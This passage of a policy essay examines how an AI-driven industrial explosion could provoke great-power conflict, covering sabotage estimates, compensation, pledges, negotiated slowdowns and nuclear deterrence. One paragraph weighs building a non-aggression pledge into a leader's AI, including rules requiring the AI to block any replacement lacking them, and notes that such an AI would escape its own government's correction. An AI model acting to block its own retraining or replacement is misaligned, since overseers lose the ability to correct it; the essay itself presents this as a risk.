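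This argument concerns AI projects, which rely on a few huge buildings. An industrial explosion would be spread across thousands of factories, mines and power stations, and destroying one of them would barely slow it. Sabotage could still work by hitting what all the factories need, such as the AI that runs them, the supply of advanced chips, or the power grid. Attacking those targets would achieve less as the leader built spares, which gives a rival another reason to act early.

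Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimated the chance that China would sabotage or attack American AI development and the United States would then back down. He gave about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China would sabotage or attack American AI and the United States would refuse to back down, which is the most dangerous outcome.

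Delaney's main reasons for doubt are that China would fear retaliation, might expect to catch up by copying, and would have no clear line to defend. The leading country could expand its computing capacity gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war, and this applies even more strongly to factories. But he argues that a rival could make its limits known by starting with minor attacks, leaving time for talks. He also thinks Russia has more reason than China to attempt sabotage because it has less hope of competing.

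*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that a state would stop a rival from building superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Building factories on one's own land fits that description very well. But the paper also quotes President Trump declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which weakens the first reason, because at least one government already talks as if winning the AI race would be decisive.

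They think a state might still risk nuclear war to avoid a permanent disadvantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, especially if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. They also worry that the balance of power would be hard to judge because AI capabilities can't be counted the way aircraft can, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Factories are much easier to count, which would reduce miscalculation about industrial strength but also let a rival see itself falling behind.

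The United States set a precedent for restraint in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1964.

### Buying access and sharing the gains

A leader could settle most disputes over resources with money. But a rival may refuse to sell copper at any price if it fears that the copper would help the leader grow and dominate it, even if the trade would otherwise suit both sides.

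Sharing the gains addresses that fear more directly. If peace made the stake in the example five times larger, while war left it at 10, the rival's one-tenth share would be worth 5, more than the 4 it could get from a war today with light losses. The payments would also be affordable. If the American economy grew 27-fold, giving China an amount equal to its entire current output each year would cost the United States about 2.5% of American output.

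Paying off a rival would work only if it cared more about its wealth than its rank and believed that the payments would continue. An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that a guaranteed share of the new wealth would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war, but that nobody could guarantee it because a dominant country could stop paying whenever it liked.

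Fearon suggests that a rising state can compensate a rival more reliably by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, which reduces the shift in power and with it the rival's reason to attack. European governments used to do something like this when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. A leading country today could sell its rivals robots and AI, or build factories on their land. Rivals could trust this because it would be hard to take back. But outgrowing rivals depends on keeping the best technology at home, as Davidson points out, so the most convincing way to reassure them would also stop the leading country from outgrowing them.

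The leading country might compromise by selling its rivals medicines, consumer goods and cheap energy, but not the machines that make weapons. Rivals would become rich but dependent on the leading country. A small country might well accept this, but a great power with nuclear weapons would probably ask for more.

### Pledges a rival could believe

A leader could also outgrow everyone economically while pledging never to attack them or interfere in how they govern themselves. Rivals would become relatively weak, but their citizens could be rich and free. This seems a good bargain for both sides if the leader mostly wants wealth and security, because the leader gives up only the option of conquest, and in return others have less reason to sabotage its data centres or threaten war.

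The leading country's pledge is hard to trust because it makes the pledge while it is still vulnerable and has to keep it after it becomes dominant. States that break treaties today can lose trade and allies, but those losses would barely harm a country that produced nearly everything itself. A treaty would therefore do little to reassure a rival unless breaking it had some other serious consequence for the leading country.

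One suggestion is to build the pledge into the leader's AI. Delaney mentions rules that would forbid the AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to create a replacement without the same rules. If the AI designed the weapons and ran the army, its refusal would matter. But the leader could retrain it, switch it off or train another in secret, unless it had permanently given up the power to do so. An inspector would need to know whether the leader's own government could ever get around the rules, and checking how the AI behaves wouldn't be enough to show that. Few governments would accept that loss of control, and a faulty AI that nobody could correct would endanger the leader's own people. Better lie detection, another idea from the LessWrong essay, might show that today's leaders mean what they say, but it couldn't bind their successors.

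A leader could reassure its rivals more convincingly by leaving their nuclear deterrent intact. It could agree not to build interceptors in orbit, keep its ocean installations away from submarine patrol areas, and let inspectors verify this. If it later broke its pledge, it would still face the threat of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles. Such limits are possible but can end quickly, as this treaty did when the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

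Delaney offers another reason for hope. Even a leader able to defeat its rival could lose several cities if a few dozen of the rival's warheads might survive, and it would also have to divert resources from growth. A leader that was already rich would then have little reason to break its pledge. This reason for hope would vanish if the leader's defences became nearly perfect, so the quality of those defences matters more than the wording of the pledge.

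### Agreeing to slow down

A slower pace would help with both kinds of quarrel by postponing disputes over resources and, as in the fishing-ground example, giving the leading country more time to compensate its rivals. But, as Shulman argues, no country could safely slow down alone, so all the great powers would have to agree.

Pimpale thinks nuclear-armed rivals might bargain, since each would fear helplessness more than it would value dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 5 to each side, helplessness −10, and an agreement to grow together 0. With even odds of winning a race, racing is worth −2.5, so both sides prefer the agreement. A side that rates its chances above two in three would rather race. This is why Pimpale doubts that a clear leader would sign an agreement, and why governments would do better to negotiate early.

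They would also have to prepare well in advance. Tracking the world's AI chips, for instance, would take years of work on equipment, inspection and politics, and Shulman warns that fast growth could outpace that work. He compares the problem to a prime minister elected in 1800 still being in office today, since an industrial explosion could fit two centuries of change into a single term.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses in AI development. Armies want the dangerous abilities that a pause would forbid, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could help, because it would give states the leverage to demand inspections and the inspected state a reason to accept them. AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets.

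A limit on physical growth would be easier to check than a limit on AI. Governments can use satellites to count factories and estimate the size of data centres, but not to see which programs are running inside. They could cap power generation, for example, or heat, for which Shulman has suggested quotas. The cap wouldn't need to be the same for each country. In Powell's model, the rival fights when its position is about to worsen too quickly, so an agreement that let the leader pull ahead slowly could prevent a war, though the leader might see little benefit in advancing so slowly.

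Such an agreement might also come after a limited fight. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably restrain its own in return for an American slowdown. That would make an agreement easier for the United States to accept, but reaching one this way depends on the sabotage not escalating out of control.

### What nuclear threats can protect

Nuclear threats are believable when a state would rather risk destruction than lose what it is defending. Goldstein and Salib think this is true of a country's own territory and little else. They note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In their view, the country that lost the AI race could still defend its homeland but could no longer police the world. The winner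 might fight proxy wars almost at will, as long as it did not attack the territory of other nuclear powers.

Deterrence would probably do little to protect shared resources. A rival couldn't plausibly threaten to destroy Los Angeles because an American solar field had displaced its fishing fleet, or because American satellites had filled an orbit it wanted. The exception is the parts of the sea and sky that a rival's nuclear deterrent depends on. A state that thought it was about to lose its submarines or warning satellites would believe its homeland was at stake, and its opponent would have to take its nuclear threats seriously.

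The same limits apply to the leader. It would have to defend a power station in the middle of the Pacific with ships, aircraft and drones, and the station would be vulnerable at first. But conventional forces grow with industry, so after its industry had doubled a few times, the leader could probably guard whatever it built at sea and replace satellites faster than anyone could shoot them down.

To defend its interests outside its borders, a rival could still use the risk of war as a bargaining tool. It could send warships into a disputed area and let the danger rise, since nobody would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack. Suppose such a standoff carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, which would do damage of 6 to each side. The leader, which would otherwise get 9, would have an expected loss of 1. The rival, which would otherwise get only 1, would have an expected loss of 0.2, so it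 might hold out longer. If the damage were 50, the expected losses would be 5.4 and 4.6, and most of the rival's advantage would disappear.

Countries without nuclear weapons could not make nuclear threats. Chile's copper and the calm equatorial waters around Indonesia would be safe only if the leader preferred to buy or rent them, or if another nuclear power was willing to take risks to protect them.
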